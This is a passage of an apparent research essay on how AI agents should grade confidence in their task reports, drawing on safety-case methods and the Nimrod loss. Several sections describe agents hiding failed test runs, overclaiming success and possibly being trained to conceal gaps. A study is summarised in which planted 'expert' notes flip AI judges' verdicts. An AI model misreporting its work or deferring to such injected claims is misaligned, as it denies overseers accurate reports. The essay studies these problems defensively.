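| Check | Passes if right | Passes if wrong | Ratio for a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
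|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| End-to-end test | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Unit tests, if the only possible fault is the time zone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The bottom row may describe the invoice agent's actual situation. If the only realistic fault is that the database holds New York time, tests with UTC sample times pass whether or not the fault is present, so a thousand more would leave the belief at 0.7.

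A failed unit test is strong evidence of a fault, but a passing one is only weak evidence that the code is correct. One reason people overrate passing tests may be that they remember the times a failure revealed a real fault and assume a pass is equally informative.

All of these inputs are guesses, and the answer depends on them. If the unit tests would pass 90% of the time when the change is wrong, the belief rises only to 0.72. If they would pass 30% of the time, it rises to 0.89.

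Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach in their Assurance 2.0 framework. They trace it to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They argue that people usually find it easier to estimate how likely a result is given a claim than how likely the claim is given the result. But in most cases they do not advise putting numbers on either. Asking how likely the same result would be if the claim were false, and answering "low", "medium" or "high", gives much of the benefit of using numbers.

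They also show how asking the question can expose a badly worded result. "Passed N tests" is little evidence of reliability, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. The result has to be N passes in a row with no other failures.

Agents can create the same problem. Suppose a test depends on timing and passes 60% of the time on faulty code. An agent that runs it up to three times and stops at the first pass will get a pass on faulty code about 94% of the time. If the agent reports only that pass, the developer's belief should rise only from 0.7 to 0.71. An agent should therefore report failed attempts along with the final result, unless it has found and fixed what caused them.

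### Passing confidence up an argument

Most claims depend on several others. Suppose the claim that each invoice shows the right date depends on three, and a developer gives each a probability:

- The tests ran on the final version of the code: 0.95.
- The code converts UTC to local time correctly: 0.90.
- The stored times are in UTC: 0.80.

If the three claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their probabilities, 0.684. If the developer does not know how they are related, adding up the doubts gives a safer figure. The doubts of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 add up to 0.35, so the probability is at least 0.65. It is at most 0.80, because all three claims cannot be more likely to be true than the least likely one.

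If the developer then lowers the guess about the stored times to 0.5, the product falls to 0.43 and the lower bound to 0.35. This one guess, which may have had no evidence behind it, changes the invoice change from probably right to probably wrong.

The calculation is more useful for deciding what to check next. With the original figures, confirming the time zone would raise the product from 0.684 to 0.855, while confirming the conversion code would raise it only to 0.76. But the developer needs only a rough ranking to choose the next check, because when a claim depends on several others all being true, confirming the least certain one always helps most.

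In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of a safety case for an AI system. The claim was that a company would detect a new type of cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. It depended on seven parts, such as the claim that monitoring detects every new attack within a day. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of between 0.6 and 0.9 for the parts gave 0.17. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the lower bound on the claim's probability was zero.

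For the whole claim to reach 95%, each of its seven parts would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect that to be extremely hard, because some parts are predictions about people, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. A complete safety case would also have many more parts.

These methods penalise thoroughness. An agent that divides its work into 20 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, gets an overall probability of 0.36, while an agent that makes one vague claim rated at 0.95 keeps the full 0.95. A company that ranked task reports by this figure would reward agents for listing fewer of the things their work depends on.

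Getting the probabilities in the first place is also difficult. Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The copies took on different professional roles, gave their estimates, and revised them after seeing a summary of the others', for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning that they more closely matched how often events happened. The panel then estimated how likely eight doubts about the safety case were to hold up. Over ten repetitions, the estimates for each doubt had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

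The estimates can be consistent and still be wrong, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake. They are also hard to check, because doubts about a safety case rarely have known answers.

### Counting the doubts that remain

Baconian probability counts doubts, called defeaters, instead of estimating how likely a claim is to be true. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that $x|y$, read "x out of y", means engineers have identified $y$ defeaters and resolved $x$ of them. It is not a fraction, so 3|4 does not mean a 75% chance that the claim is true. Confidence grows as engineers find and resolve more defeaters, but the method does not define by how much.

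Suppose the invoice agent raises four doubts: the tests may have run on an old version, the conversion may mishandle daylight saving time, some billing addresses may be missing, and the database may hold New York time. If it resolves all but the last, the result is 3|4. An agent that resolves the same three doubts but never thinks of the fourth gets 3|3, which looks better even though that agent knows less about what could be wrong.

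Graydon points out in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that if engineers have missed an important defeater, the Baconian probability can be high while the claim is probably false. Graydon adds that expert estimates of ordinary probability could be too high for the same reason, so switching to percentages would not solve the problem.

The count also treats all doubts alike. An agent could raise 20 trivial doubts, resolve them in a minute and report 23|24. A developer learns much more from knowing which doubt remains. The "Not checked" and "Assumed" entries already give that information, and a score would only distract from it.

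### Graydon and Holloway's objection

The most thorough criticism of these calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). It reviews twelve methods. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which calculate how belief in one claim affects belief in others. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, which separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The last takes weighted averages.

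Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. For the other three, they had no worked example they could reproduce or adapt.

In one example, a safety argument covered 21 hazards with good evidence for each, and the method gave the overall claim a score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard strongly unfavourable. The score fell only to 0.765, and the argument still counted as acceptable. Next they merged 19 of the hazards into one, and the score dropped to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

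Good evidence about some hazards had hidden a serious problem with another, and the size of the effect depended on how the list of hazards was divided up. Averaging would distort task reports in the same way. If an agent gives 20 claims a confidence of 0.95 and one a confidence of 0.05, the average is still 0.91, even if the weak claim is an essential one, such as that the program starts.

In another method, Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Such a small drop is especially worrying for agents, because an incomplete list of requirements is one of the hardest gaps to detect.

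A third method used a questionnaire about the people who compiled the hazard list. One question was whether there was information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. The correct answer for them is yes, which the method turned into high confidence in their work. A form for agents would have the same flaw if it had a field for whether a test log exists but none for what the log contains.

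The evidence for the methods was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. Their judgments differed from the method's results by roughly one point, about as much as the students differed from their own earlier judgments. But the researchers seem to have used the same data to set up the method and to test it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had seen a presentation of the method rather than its results.

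Graydon and Holloway argue that whoever proposes a method has to show that it works, and that a precise figure can attract more trust than it deserves. They do not claim that probability theory is wrong. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether high scores go with fewer accidents. Similar results between people are not enough, because a method that always gave "medium confidence" would pass that test.

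Practitioners seem to share their doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively.

The objection about missing data is somewhat weaker for agents. Accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential, whereas agents finish large numbers of tasks and people often learn later whether the work was right. A company could measure how often its agents' claims of success turn out to be true and use that rate as a starting belief. It would need a separate rate for each kind of work, since reports that mentioned no problem were right far more often in tau2-bench than in OverclaimBench. It would also have to update the rates regularly as models change.

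### The defenders' reply

The defenders accept part of the criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying probabilities or adding up doubts. In their December 2025 technical report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, they concede that both methods give very low figures for large arguments and take almost no account of how the argument works. They no longer recommend either for general use.

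Their new method chooses a formula according to how the supporting claims relate to each other. If the claims cover separate hazards, it averages the confidence in them, weighted by the risk from each hazard. If they are independent reasons to believe the same thing, it multiplies the doubts, so more evidence raises confidence. For example, testing might give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code might give 90%. Multiplying the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

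Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the new method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. An important reason is that engineers calculate a figure only after they have checked that the argument is logically sound and dealt with every defeater. A failed test would have stopped the process before that calculation, so an average could not hide it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a disastrous decision. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on misleading numerical risk estimates that left out much of what the engineers feared. Bloomfield and Rushby treat figures as an extra tool for comparing costs and risks, and keep logic and the search for defeaters as the main test.

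The new method can still give odd answers. If the engineers in the 99.5% example are only 90% sure that the testing and the analysis are independent enough, the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gives 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. But even if the testing and the analysis overlapped completely, the engineers would still have that 95%. Using 95% for the remaining 10% chance brings the total to about 99%.

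A method can avoid known counterexamples and still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway asked for experiments or historical records, and better formulas cannot replace either.

Even an accurate method might take too long. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated how long it would take to assess confidence in an assurance case with about 350 elements. Their model gave 13 hours for their own method, Certus, 14 for one that uses Bayesian networks, and 26 for one that uses Dempster–Shafer theory. They did not time anyone, and the model assumes that judging each piece of evidence takes five minutes. At that rate, a developer would need 25 minutes for a task report with five pieces of evidence, while the agent might have taken only ten minutes to make the invoice change.

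### Grading without numbers

In Certus, users can rate a claim in words instead of numbers, choosing among nine levels from "reject" to "certain". They can also set a claim's level to the lowest among the claims that support it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines its grades by what a check covered and its result, so nobody has to estimate a degree of belief.

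Their system examines an agent's work after the agent finishes. AI models in six separate roles identify the agent's claims, work out what to check, criticise the proposed checks, choose how to do them, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict, so no model can declare that the work passes. Four of the rules could also apply to task reports.

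Evidence about an agent's work can come from the log of its actions or from examining the files it delivered. The log may cover a version that the agent later edited, so log entries can neither prove nor disprove that the delivered work meets a requirement. They are good evidence of what the agent did, but weaker evidence that the result works.

Conclusive evidence settles whether the requirement is met as written. Limited evidence, such as a careful reading of the code, supports the requirement only if certain assumptions hold, and the system has to list them. Limited evidence cannot refute a requirement.

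An intermediate claim cannot have a better status than the weakest claim it depends on. This limit, which resembles the defeater rule in Assurance 2.0, does not apply to the final verdict on the work, because an agent can reason badly and still deliver the right result. A mistake in the agent's argument therefore removes some support without showing that the work is wrong.

The model that sets the acceptance criteria sees the task and some basic information about the starting files, but not the agent's log, report or finished work. The agent therefore cannot replace a criterion such as "each invoice shows the customer's local date" with an easier one such as "all tests pass".

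The final verdict is one of five grades:

| Verdict | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check held, with conclusive evidence | Checks on the company's database confirm the date on every invoice |
| Supported | Every required check held, but some of the evidence is limited | The code that writes the times uses UTC, assuming no other program writes them |
| Partial | Every check that ran held, but at least one could not run | The unit tests pass, but there is no database |
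| Unverified | A check did not finish, or all the evidence comes from the log | The only sign that the tests passed is an entry in the log |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a requirement is not met | An invoice shows 31 March instead of 1 April |

The invoice change would be graded "partial". This is less precise than 0.684, but a developer can see what it means and what would improve it. It also avoids the problem with "fair chance", because "partial" refers to a check that could not run rather than to somebody's confidence.

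Sun, Chen and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They used it to pick the best of five recorded attempts at each task. For 53 of the tasks, the choice made no difference because all five attempts had passed or all five had failed. For the other 36, Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a passing attempt first, or tied for first, 30 times. A method that scores attempts from their logs did so 24 times with the same AI model, GPT-5.6-luna.

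Of the 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Tiny differences therefore determined how the scoring method ranked the attempts, although nothing suggests that these differences meant much.

The comparison slightly favors the new system because a scheme with few grades produces more ties than one with detailed scores, and a tie counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed. The scoring method's strongest published version, which used a different model, also did better, succeeding on about 28 of the 36 tasks. The remaining difference of two tasks is too small to show that grades are better than scores. Agent-as-a-Verifier also ran checks on the finished work, which the scoring method did not, and that could explain much of its advantage.

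The system can return failed checks to an agent while it is still working, so that the agent can fix them. With this help, the same agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without it. But the agent attempted each task only once under each condition, and it took about ten times as long with help. Producing an attempt took about three minutes, while checking a finished one took tens of minutes.

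The system failed six times in the selection test. In two cases, it rejected the only passing attempt because it read one requirement too literally. For instance, one task named three software libraries, and the system rejected the attempt because the agent also used a standard part of the programming language. In another two, it could not run the decisive checks. In the last two, it approved failing work because it had compared that work with something the agent had produced.

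### The agent's own test as a second witness

In those last two failures, the checks were not independent. In one, an agent had to recover a damaged database, and the system checked the answer against the agent's own repaired copy, so an answer based on a wrong repair would still match. Sun, Chen and colleagues repeated the check with a stronger model, which made the same mistake.

An agent's test of its own code has a similar weakness. If the invoice agent believes the database holds UTC, it will write code that expects UTC and test it with UTC sample times. The test can catch a mistake in the code, but it can't reveal that the database holds times in another zone.

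A new test adds little if it has the same blind spot as the earlier ones, because its likelihood ratio is then close to 1. After the 48 unit tests pass, belief in the invoice change is 0.79. Suppose the agent writes another test that, taken alone, would pass with probability 0.99 if the change is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. If the new test is independent of the others, a pass raises the belief to 0.86. If it shares their blind spot, it will probably miss a fault they missed. If it would pass 95% of the time when the change is wrong and the first tests have passed, the belief rises only to 0.80.

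Barrett and colleagues give the general rule, which comes from Bayes' theorem. If $A$ is the evidence one already has and $B$ is the new result, then

$$P(C \mid A, B) = P(C \mid A) \times \frac{P(B \mid A, C)}{P(B \mid A)}$$

The fraction is how many times more likely the new result makes the claim. It is largest when the new result would be surprising given only the old evidence, but expected if the claim is also true. After 48 tests have passed, a 49th with the same kind of sample data would be expected to pass too, so its passing makes the claim only slightly more likely.

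When nobody knows how much two pieces of evidence overlap, the possible range for their combined confidence can be wide. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two pieces that each provide 49% confidence. Together they provide 74% if they are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they cover exactly the same doubts, to 98%, if they cover no doubts in common.

Tests by other people can overlap too. One Terminal-Bench task was to write a fast routine for a matrix calculation, and two tests checked whether the answers were correct. Both used the same random seed, so they checked the same single example for each size of matrix, and the second test added almost nothing. A faulty solution got full marks, but Agent-as-a-Verifier found a matrix on which the solution failed.

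An agent can make its own test more informative with little extra work. When it fixes a bug, it can run the new test on the old code first. If the test passes there too, it doesn't distinguish the faulty version from the repaired one. The agent can also take sample data from the real system, or expected results from the user's request, instead of inventing them. For the invoice change, one real record and the date the customer should see would be better evidence than dozens of invented times.

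Having another agent review the work helps less than it seems if both agents use the same model or start from the same summary. It is better to give the reviewer the original request and the finished files, and to show it the report only after it has decided what to check.

### What to use in a short report

Grades suit a task report better than probabilities. A figure such as "79% confident" would combine the developer's starting belief, the strength of the tests and several guesses, and a reader could not separate them. Numbers are still useful when they report a count that a reader can check, such as "The test failed in 3 of 200 runs".

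The report needs only one overall grade, and the weakest requirement should determine it. For the invoice change, the agent could add a line at the top:

> **Status:** Partly checked. The dates are unconfirmed until the database tests run and someone confirms that stored times are in UTC.

This rule, like the defeater rule, should not apply to trivial matters. Agent-as-a-Verifier separates requirements that the work must meet from those it should meet, and failing a "should" requirement cannot make the verdict "refuted". A task report could similarly leave minor preferences out of the overall grade and mention them further down.

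Grades lose some information. Two independent checks with likelihood ratios of 5 would together raise a belief of 0.7 to 0.98, but a claim backed by two pieces of limited evidence is still graded only "supported". This loss is acceptable in a short report because people tend to overestimate how independent their evidence is, and agents often write their own tests.

Each entry under "Checked" should also include the most important fault the check could have missed. The invoice report already does this with "Every sample time in them is in UTC". That sentence gives a developer the main lesson of the likelihood ratio without any arithmetic, and someone who knows the database may see the problem at once.

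The agent should not choose the overall grade alone. The program that decides whether a task needs the full format could also lower the grade. The third premise holds only in part, because deciding what a test would have missed takes judgment. A program can sort much of the evidence, but somebody still has to think of the database's time zone. For an ordinary change, the agent and the person who reads its report can do that. A separate verifier that takes tens of minutes makes sense before an action that is hard to reverse, where a mistake would do far more harm than the wait.

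## Criticisms of safety cases and whether they apply to agents

A task report modelled on a safety case could inherit the faults of safety cases. Besides objecting to numerical confidence, critics argue that safety cases hide problems in paperwork, lead people to find what they hoped to find, and have little evidence to show that they work. Some of these faults would be worse in agents' reports, but others would be easier to catch.

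### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot air duct. The aircraft's design had made this possible for years.

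The aircraft had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

According to the Review's executive summary (in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the duct. For many open hazards, the reports contained only a vague recommendation for "further work".

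The gap was therefore on record, but at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The MOD team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The MOD team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published, BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly and apologised.

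Recording a gap is thus different from disclosing it. An agent's log corresponds to BAE Systems' reports, and its task report corresponds to the handover meeting. The risk that a recorded gap goes unnoticed is greater with agents, because few developers seem to open the log, but it is also easier to reduce. A program can count the open entries and print the number at the top of the report, regardless of what the agent writes. The MOD team would have found it much harder to sign off a safety case with "40% of hazards open" on its first page.

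A count covers only the gaps that somebody has listed, however, and H73 at least had a number.

The later history of H73 also shows a weakness in letting whoever asked for the work decide which doubts to accept. The MOD team was the customer, and it accepted this doubt on what Haddon-Cave called a "manifestly inadequate" basis. A report should describe what happens if the doubt proves right, because "Some invoices will show the wrong day" is harder to approve without thinking than a label such as "open" or "tolerable".

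The safety case also contained false claims, and the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, lists several in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist in that part of the aircraft. According to the safety case, the duct was in use only while the engines started, but crews routinely used it in flight. The chance of a leak from a fuel coupling was given as one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight.

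Air and ground crews could have corrected some of these errors, but most did not know the safety case existed. Similarly, somebody at the company probably knows which time zone the database uses, but the invoice report's "Assumed" entry is useful only if that person sees it.

### Starting from the conclusion

Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew.

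In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that a general weakness of safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion one already holds and overlook evidence against it. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe start with that conclusion.

Many defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a problem. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists it first among three weaknesses of current practice. Wilkinson also accepts it in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a rebuttal of Leveson's paper, but argues that she pays too little attention to the regulator. He says regulators in Britain and Australia rigorously challenge the safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations because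 of this bias.

This criticism applies more strongly to agents. An agent's report also starts from a conclusion that everyone wants, that the task is complete, and the agent has spent its whole session working towards it. Wilkinson's answer mostly fails here because no regulator reads task reports. An AI reviewer could challenge the reports instead, but only if it can avoid deferring to a conclusion that someone else has already reached.

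### A false note to an AI judge

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether AI judges can do this. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models. They had an agent's full log and could run code, query databases and inspect files. They assessed work from five datasets, which included database changes, file management, web research and software repairs. Separate programs established whether each agent had really succeeded.

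Each judge first assessed an item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence to the judge's instructions, claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, and the judge assessed the item three more times. The researchers counted a change from a correct majority verdict to a wrong one as a harmful flip.

Every judge made harmful flips on every dataset, and the rate reached 40% in the worst combination. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. Both with and without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but it failed the agent when the note was included.

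In 67% to 75% of harmful flips by the two Claude models, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the supposed expert. This is closer to deference than to the bias Leveson described, in which people fail to look for unwelcome evidence. In the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin had already objected that safety engineers were using "confirmation bias" too broadly. The distinction affects the remedy, because more evidence will not help a judge that already has enough and defers anyway.

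Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The false note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it sometimes led the judge to correct a mistake, which the researchers called a "helpful flip".

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A line warning the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| A checklist requiring observed evidence for every criterion | 16% | 19% |
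| Advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A second pass that overturns a "fail" with no specific observed failure behind it | 16% | 29% |

The checklist result shows that a reviewer can fill in the evidence correctly and still give the wrong verdict. The same could happen with the task report, which also requires evidence beside each claim.

The warning line worked much better, although it also removed many helpful flips. If the judge alone is right on a share $a$ of items, the line prevents harmful flips on $13a$ percent of items and loses helpful ones on $18(1-a)$ percent. It therefore improves accuracy when $a$ is above about 0.58, at least when the note always contradicts the judge. A less accurate judge would not be much use anyway. But the researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it would probably help less with an unfamiliar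 kind.

It is harder to say how much an agent's own report would sway a judge. The notes had the strongest effect when they cited an expert and the weakest when they cited an earlier AI judge, and they had about half the usual effect when placed inside the agent's log. Those results suggest that an agent's report would have less influence than a note citing an expert. But agents nearly always report success, and the effect of false notes of success varied by dataset. They misled the judges less than false notes of failure did on four datasets, but more on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Even a note that read "I only skimmed this", followed by a hesitant guess, overturned about a tenth of correct verdicts.

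So the bias carries over to AI reviewers, though the study tested readers rather than authors. The result also supports the earlier advice to show a reviewer the request and the finished files before the report.

### Accident rates and missing evidence

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. He helped develop the British offshore regime, so he is not neutral, but his objection is fair because such a specific claim needs data.

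The favourable evidence is not much better. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, an official evaluation in 1995 estimated that the regime had cut the average individual risk offshore by about 70%. The evaluation relied on figures from the operating companies and estimated risk rather than counting accidents. The regulator had accepted all 225 safety cases it assessed for existing installations, many only after companies committed to major improvements.

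Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work on safety cases themselves, but in *Safety Cases* they agree with Sujan and colleagues that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. The main study they found relied on earlier literature and interviews, and they describe reports of successful projects as little more than "detailed anecdotes". Good experiments are difficult, partly because nobody will pay to assure the same aircraft twice. They add that weak evidence does not show that safety cases fail, and that the evidence for most other safety methods is also weak.

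This criticism currently applies to the proposed task report, because nobody has tested the format on readers. But the objection is much weaker in principle, because a company can test the format at modest cost. It can give an agent the same task a hundred times, ask for the short report in half the runs and the longer one in the rest, and compare how many readers of each report carry out the missing tests.

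Habli and colleagues argue that researchers should also explain how a method is supposed to work and compare it with a rival. Task reports might work in at least two ways. Writing the report may prompt the agent to check its assumptions, and reading it may improve the reader's decision.

An experiment could separate the effect of writing the report from the effect of reading it. The agent would write the full report, but the reader would see only "Done". If the finished work is still better than it is without a report, writing the report helped. A sensible alternative is a program that lists the tests that did not run, since it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. The full report is worth having only if it adds something to that list.

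Interviews with engineers give some support to the first explanation. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and experts for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, and three said that building a case made their thinking more rigorous. One described noticing an unsupported statement: "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" The interviews recorded people's impressions and did not measure whether their thinking improved. Brown and colleagues' judges also show that an AI model can go through the right steps without changing its verdict.

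Habli and colleagues also expect the benefit to depend on the system. More rigour might do little for aircraft brakes, which engineers understand well, but prevent accidents involving software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. Similarly, testing task reports only on routine code changes could miss their value on unfamiliar work.

### A method borrowed in part

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers who write safety cases for whole models have borrowed the name and the basic idea but left out much of the method. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports it. Developers also tend to build the case around the moment of release. The paper points out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering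 decisions throughout its development, not just because the test aircraft did not crash.

Researchers often justify AI safety cases by pointing to the long use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. Critics argue that this justification fails if the AI versions leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

An agent's task report borrows little from safety cases, so the parts that seem useful, such as separate marks for assumptions and for unfinished checks, need to be tested on agents' work.

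A more serious omission is that the task report begins with what the user asked for and skips the step safety engineers start with, listing what could cause harm. An agent could do a short version of that step before it starts work. For the invoice change, it would list the ways a date could come out wrong.

An early list would also help with another weakness Hawkins describes, that companies often write the safety case after finishing the system. By then, a serious problem may be too expensive to fix. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, calls the result an "apologetic safety case", which admits that the product does not quite work as intended, "but it's OK because...". In the Military Aviation Authority's summary of his argument, the engineers stitch together whatever evidence they have.

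Agents usually write their reports last too, but they can still change the work, since rewriting three files takes minutes and redesigning an aircraft takes years. Late reporting is therefore a smaller problem for agents, provided they treat a gap as a reason to keep working. Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of building safety cases. For a task report, the objection is right whenever the agent could run the missing test, because running a 30-second check is more useful than listing it under "Not checked".

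### Length and records

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeated his complaint that many military safety cases were far too long. He said consultants padded them to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor", and that trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Cheng and colleagues' interviewees rated difficulty navigating large cases as their most important problem.

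An agent doesn't charge more for a longer report, but it can write one with almost no effort, so the criticism of bulk clearly applies more strongly to agents. If an agent disclosed the UTC assumption only on page 31 of its report, it could be no more helpful than the people at the Nimrod handover.

Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, suggested a remedy in his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He thought a safety case need only identify the methods used and show where to find the details. The rewritten invoice report does the same when it names the log file.

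Those details are easier to check when an agent did the work. Witnesses told Cullen that auditors followed paper trails without checking whether the work on the ground matched them. One reason is that checking the work itself is laborious. For example, somebody had to look at the Nimrod or its drawings to discover that the relevant bay had no fire suppression system. Human teams rarely keep a complete record of every drawing they opened and every reading they took, but an agent's software does so automatically. FaithDetector, the program by Yang and colleagues, used such records to catch most of the unfaithful claims in its test.

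False statements about what the author did should therefore be a smaller problem with agents than with human teams. This advantage disappears if the program checks only whether the agent filled in each entry, the same mistake Cullen's auditors made.

### Building in a challenge

Hawkins would have engineers challenge their own argument as they build it. After proposing how to support a claim, they look for reasons why the claim might be false or the support inadequate before moving to the next level of detail. An independent review follows once the argument is ready. An agent could do the same kind of self-check after each important decision. The best time for the invoice agent to question UTC is when it writes the conversion, because its reasons for choosing it are still available and it has not yet built anything on the choice.

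Self-criticism has limits, so a company might also instruct a separate reviewer to find flaws. Brown and colleagues found that asking a judge to check for an error shifted its assessment much less than asserting that the error was there. "Check whether any invoice could show the wrong date" is therefore a better instruction than "This change has a date bug". The second might produce a bug report even when there is no bug, which would waste time and teach people to ignore the reviewer. The reviewer should also have to supply a failing example that a program can rerun.

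Squair (2014), in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, goes further and says he would have more faith in a safety case if its writers turned it into an argument that the system is unsafe. For the Nimrod, they would have had to argue that a fire could start in the bay beside the duct and destroy the aircraft. That argument needs a source of fuel, a hot surface and no way to put out the fire. To establish the last point, they would have had to find out whether the suppression system existed.

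The opposite case is attractive for agents because writing it takes them little effort. The main risk is that an agent will argue it badly, either because it is trying to finish or because it has the same blind spot as before. A second agent with no stake in the work would be a better author. The case should end with a check, such as comparing the date on one real invoice from late in the evening with the customer's local date. Without a check, it is only an argument, and a persuasive one could make a reader doubt correct work.

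Haddon-Cave also wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to emphasise that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. He has since described safety cases as "invaluable" when people use them properly, so Nimrod is weak support for abandoning the method. Feakins and colleagues write that the MOD reviewed and rejected the change to "risk cases", and the Military Aviation Authority still defines a safety case as an argument that a system "is safe".

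The new name would probably have done little for the Nimrod, because H73 was already labelled "Open" and nobody acted on it. A change of wording might do more for agents, because an agent reads its instructions every time it writes a report. An agent told to "List what could still be wrong with this change" might report gaps that it would leave out if told to "Confirm that the change is complete". A company could try both instructions on the same hundred tasks and count the real gaps reported under each.

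## Training agents to disclose gaps

The fourth premise is that instructions or training can get an agent to disclose a gap even when doing so makes its work look worse. Ordinary training may discourage this. OpenAI has shown that training can get models to admit more, but mostly when there was a clear failure, such as a missing image or a broken instruction. Agents more often fail to report that they skipped a check they could have run.

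### How training might reward concealment

Developers train agents partly with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another AI model. It may see the agent's full records or little more than the final report.

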